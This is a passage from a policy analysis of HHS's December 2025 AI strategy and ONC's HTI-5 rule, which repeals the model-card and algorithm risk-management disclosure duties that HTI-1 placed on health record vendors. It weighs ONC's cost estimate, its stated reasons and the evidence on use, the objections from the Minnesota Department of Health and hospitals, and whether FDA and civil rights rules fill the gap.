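The January plan and the December strategy differ most in scope. In January, HHS wanted to coordinate public and private efforts across the whole health sector. In its press release, HHS (2025) described the December strategy as a "first step, focused primarily on improving internal operations, efficiency, and federal use". The fifth pillar reaches beyond the department, with the goal of promoting AI for clinical decision support and early warning. But most of the strategy concerns HHS employees, all of whom had access to ChatGPT by then, and the systems they share.

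The purpose also changed, from leading the world in "responsible AI" in January to a December vision to "maximize Departmental effectiveness" and help catalyze innovation. Equity is a theme throughout the January plan's chapters on research and care. The December strategy does not mention HTI-1, the FAVES principles or biosecurity, and its only reference to bias is a call for "unbiased peer review". It keeps commitments to privacy and civil rights.

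HHS kept more of its earlier approach to managing its own AI risks than the change of tone suggests. It retained its governance board, its public inventory of AI uses and its reliance on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. It also set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's health or rights. These include testing before deployment, independent review, continued monitoring and shutting down systems that do not comply. The January plan had promised special steps for similar categories under an earlier White House memo. According to Crossan, divisions had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place, and Minor could grant waivers case by case. These requirements for HHS's own systems are more concrete than most of what the January plan asked of hospitals.

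The December strategy also suggests measures of success, such as staff time saved and fewer deaths from sepsis. It sets no targets for them, so it would be hard to say whether HHS had failed.

Published reactions to the strategy were fairly mild. Representative Jay Obernolte, one of the four Republicans who had challenged Tripathi over assurance laboratories, praised its "rigorous risk management" in the HHS press release. Crossan, writing for the law firm Holland & Knight, observed that HHS seemed to be deploying AI while still assessing its risks, when it could have finished the assessment first. The strategy partly addresses this by calling for high-impact systems to be tested before deployment, but existing systems had several months, until the April deadline, to comply. In The Washington Times (2025), Angelica Gianchandani, who teaches marketing at New York University, compared the moment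 to the early days of the car, when people adapted "long before policy caught up".

On 23 December 2025, HHS asked the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, Health Law Advisor reported. That same month, ONC proposed removing the source attributes that the January plan had set out to standardize.

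## The repeal of the disclosure duties in 2026

ONC proposed ending HTI-1's disclosure duties less than a year after they took effect. HHS announced the proposed rule, HTI-5, on 22 December 2025, citing President Trump's order on deregulation and his aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI. The Federal Register published it a week later, and the public had until 27 February 2026 to comment. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026, two days before its publication.

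Most of the final rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and three amendments follow on 1 January 2027, according to the review *Department of Health and Human Services* by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The duties therefore still formally applied to vendors in early December 2026, and they will have lasted almost exactly two years.

### A smaller rule with the same AI repeal

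ONC stopped well short of the overhaul it first proposed, as Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*. It also put off its decisions on information blocking (practices that obstruct access to patients' records), according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

| | Proposal, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
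|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed | 34 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Criteria left alone | 19 | 39 |
| Privacy and security criteria | Remove all 13 | Main requirements kept |
| Model cards and risk management | Remove | Removed |
| Information blocking changes | Several | Deferred |
| Estimated saving | $1.53 billion | $1.55 billion |

The final rule kept the proposed AI repeal intact. According to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, vendors no longer have to provide source attributes or let users see and edit them. They also no longer have to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply, or keep reviewing the attributes and their risk practices. Pennic's description of the risk management change as relief from "federal certification audits" overstates how strict the old rules were, since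 vendors mostly attested to their own compliance under HTI-1.

The repeal also covers requirements that predate HTI-1. The deleted paragraphs included the shorter list of attributes for tools that follow preset rules, such as guideline reminders. Since 2012, certified software had needed to show the source or citation behind that kind of decision support.

The decision support criterion itself remains. Under the proposal, certified software would still have to support both rule-based and predictive tools, according to the law firm Reed Smith. ONC also proposed to keep the function that lets users comment on rule-based alerts. It planned to shorten the list of patient data that predictive tools must be able to use, because vendors had complained about supporting items of little predictive value, such as the patient's type of phone number.

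That last change was a sensible trim. ONC could also have cut the model card from 31 attributes to the handful that a buyer most needs, such as the results of outside tests. It did not discuss a shorter card when it explained the repeal.

### The estimated saving

The $1.55 billion is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely, starting in 2027. ONC used a discount rate of 7% a year, and $108.1 million divided by 0.07 is about $1.54 billion. The total saved over the first few years is much smaller than $1.55 billion.

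The figure also covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards alone cost vendors. The total rose slightly even though ONC dropped 20 of the planned removals. Either those removals had added very little to the total or ONC changed other parts of its calculation.

In the proposal, ONC counted the time and effort vendors would save, and expected no costs apart from the time people spent reading the proposal, which it put at $284,132 for 644 reviewers. More importantly, it put no value on any information that hospitals would lose. That omission is defensible only if nobody was using the information, so the case for repeal depended heavily on whether anyone read the cards.

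### ONC's reasons

ONC's first argument for repeal was that presidential policy had changed. In HTI-1, it had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and the other on AI. President Trump revoked both, and his own AI order directed agencies to revisit actions taken under Biden's AI order. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the disclosure duties more than six months before Biden signed that order, but said that many of its assumptions and objectives had matched the order's goals. By itself, this is a weak reason for repeal, because although Trump's order explains why ONC reconsidered the duties, they could have remained in force without Biden's.

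ONC's practical reasons were stronger, and the first was that hardly anyone seemed to use the cards. Vendors had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also had no public evidence that the rule had led hospitals to drop a poor algorithm or test an algorithm on their own patients. ONC had assumed that hospitals would find the information valuable, and it concluded that this assumption "was incorrect".

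Secondly, ONC no longer believed its forecast of the benefits. In HTI-1 it had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more accurate tools, and that this could save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone. It now said it had found no published research showing that the disclosures improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

Third, the duties applied to some companies but not to their competitors. The EHR Association, which represents record vendors, complained to ONC in April 2025 that certified vendors faced rigorous requirements while many other technology companies selling similar tools did not, which it called "simply unacceptable". ONC agreed that its legal powers did not let it treat similar products alike.

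Finally, vendors said the requirements were holding back innovation. ONC offered no measurement of this, and Tripathi had offered none in 2023 when he predicted the opposite.

### How good the evidence on use was

ONC was right that supporters of the cards had little evidence that they worked. If hospitals had been switching off bad algorithms because of something they read in a source attribute, one might expect at least a few to have said so publicly. But ONC greatly overstated what this lack of evidence shows.

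Researchers had little time before ONC's proposal. The vendors' letter about clinicians' lack of interest came even earlier, in the fourth month of the new regime. Research on hospital software is slow. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, for example, came out about two years after the period it covered. A comparable study of the model cards would probably not have appeared before ONC decided.

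It is also unclear who would have produced the evidence. HTI-1 required vendors to let users see the attributes, but not to publish how often users looked at them. Vendors could presumably have checked their own systems, but they were also the companies asking for relief. A hospital that reads a card and decides against a tool has little reason to announce it. ONC required vendors to report on tests of their products in real settings, and those reports might have provided useful evidence, but ONC eased enforcement of the requirements in June 2025.

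ONC's first point was about clinicians during care, and a nurse with a deteriorating patient probably won't stop to study a model's training data. But HTI-1 didn't depend on clinicians reading this information during care, because the users with access could be a hospital's informatics team. One careful reader on that team could affect every patient whose care involves the tool. ONC mentioned administrators when it described the missing evidence, but it cited no survey of the people who buy or oversee these tools.

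Such a survey would have needed to establish at least whether vendors had filled in the optional entries and whether hospitals had acted on what they found. A count of views could not show why a card went unread. Hospitals might ignore a card because it was full of "not available" notices and therefore useless, which would be an argument for stricter disclosure, or because they prefer to test tools themselves, which would support ONC's position.

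### The objections

The Minnesota Department of Health defended the cards in terms close to Tripathi's. It called them a "nutrition label" that helps providers understand and vet AI products. Without details such as the demographics of the training data, it warned, providers might be unable to evaluate tools properly. It accepted that the Biden orders were gone but argued that the concerns about transparency, bias and unsuitable patient populations remained. This answers ONC's argument from presidential policy better than its argument about use, because the department described how a card can help a hospital that reads it.

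Hospitals only partly shared the vendors' position. TechTarget reported that the American Hospital Association supported removing duplicate criteria but disagreed with ONC in several areas. Its account of the disagreements begins with the privacy and security criteria and the decision support change.

The vendors' complaint about unequal treatment was probably the most persuasive argument for repeal. Under HTI-1, a health record vendor had to document its sepsis model, while a start-up selling a competing model usually did not. This was unfair to the vendor and could push hospitals towards the less documented product. Extending the duties to the start-up would also have fixed the problem, but ONC lacked the power to do so. Repeal treats the two companies equally, but it leaves hospitals with no guaranteed information about either model.

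ONC's general case for cutting certification requirements does not fit model cards well. ONC did not expect vendors to remove functions such as family health histories, because certified software had included many of them for years and customers wanted them. Model cards were new, and vendors disliked maintaining them. Vendors may well leave the existing screens for displaying attributes in place, but keeping the entries current takes continuing work. The repeal saves vendors little unless they stop that work, and if they stop, hospitals may be left with descriptions that go out of date.

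### Whether other rules fill the gap

Two other sets of federal rules cover some of the same tools. In the proposal, ONC cited both as examples of its efforts to align policy with other parts of HHS, but did not argue that they could replace the model cards.

The FDA's review of medical device software is a stronger check than anything in HTI-1. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed a good deal of software from the FDA's authority, including software for hospital administration and some decision support software for clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A model that schedules appointments could therefore fall under ONC's rule but outside the FDA's authority. The critics are right that there is a gap, though it is probably widest for administrative tools and narrowest for the riskiest clinical ones.

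Congress excluded these decision support tools from review because a clinician could check their reasoning. HTI-1 had required vendors to supply some of the information that would help a hospital judge a tool. This information does not let a clinician check the reasoning in the same way, since a model card describes how developers built and tested a model but does not explain its advice about a particular patient. Still, the repeal removes information about tools that no federal reviewer has examined.

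The second set is the civil rights rule on discrimination from AI tools, which applies to hospitals that receive HHS money and remains in force after HTI-5. It does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, so a sepsis model that performed equally badly for every group of patients would not violate it.

The civil rights rule also becomes harder to follow without the cards. Under HTI-1, a hospital could check the source attributes to see whether a purchased model uses race, sex or age. Once HTI-5 takes effect, the hospital will have to ask the vendor, and ONC's certification rules will not require the vendor to reply. A large hospital system can make disclosure a condition of the contract, but a small rural hospital has much less bargaining power.

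### The final decision and the reaction

ONC kept to its position in the final rule of October 2026. It said in the statement of purpose that dropping "burdensome and unnecessary requirements" would give vendors more time for their customers' needs, and that easier certification would bring in competitors and give providers more choice. In the proposal, ONC had looked forward to creative uses of "artificial intelligence" in exchanging health data. It changed that term to "super intelligence" in the final rule.

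More choice is a benefit, particularly in a market where changing suppliers is so hard, but it does not clearly answer the critics of the repeal. A hospital choosing among five sepsis models needs comparable information about them more than a hospital choosing between two.

Vendors stood to save money and were pleased with the rule overall, but they had not wanted everything in the original plan. The EHR Association (2026) said that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, and welcomed the decision to drop some proposals that had worried the group. In the summary of its November review, GAO wrote that it "found" that the rule reduces burden and supports innovation, but in the letter itself it attributed that view to HHS. GAO was checking whether HHS had followed the required procedure, so its review is not independent support for the repeal.

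Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) complained that Washington "has stopped asking AI vendors to explain their models". It cited records from Medicare's own AI pilot, released the same week as the repeal, as an example of what checking on developers can reveal.

Health organizations had meanwhile told HHS that they wanted more help with this kind of checking. In June 2026, four months before the final rule, HHS leaders described the responses to the department's request for ideas on AI in clinical care. Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the sector wanted HHS to coordinate its AI policy, support governance and help with evaluating tools. These requests suggest that hospitals had some use for information about how well a model works, though they don't prove that hospitals valued the model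 cards. Hospitals may have asked for help because the cards had not given them enough.
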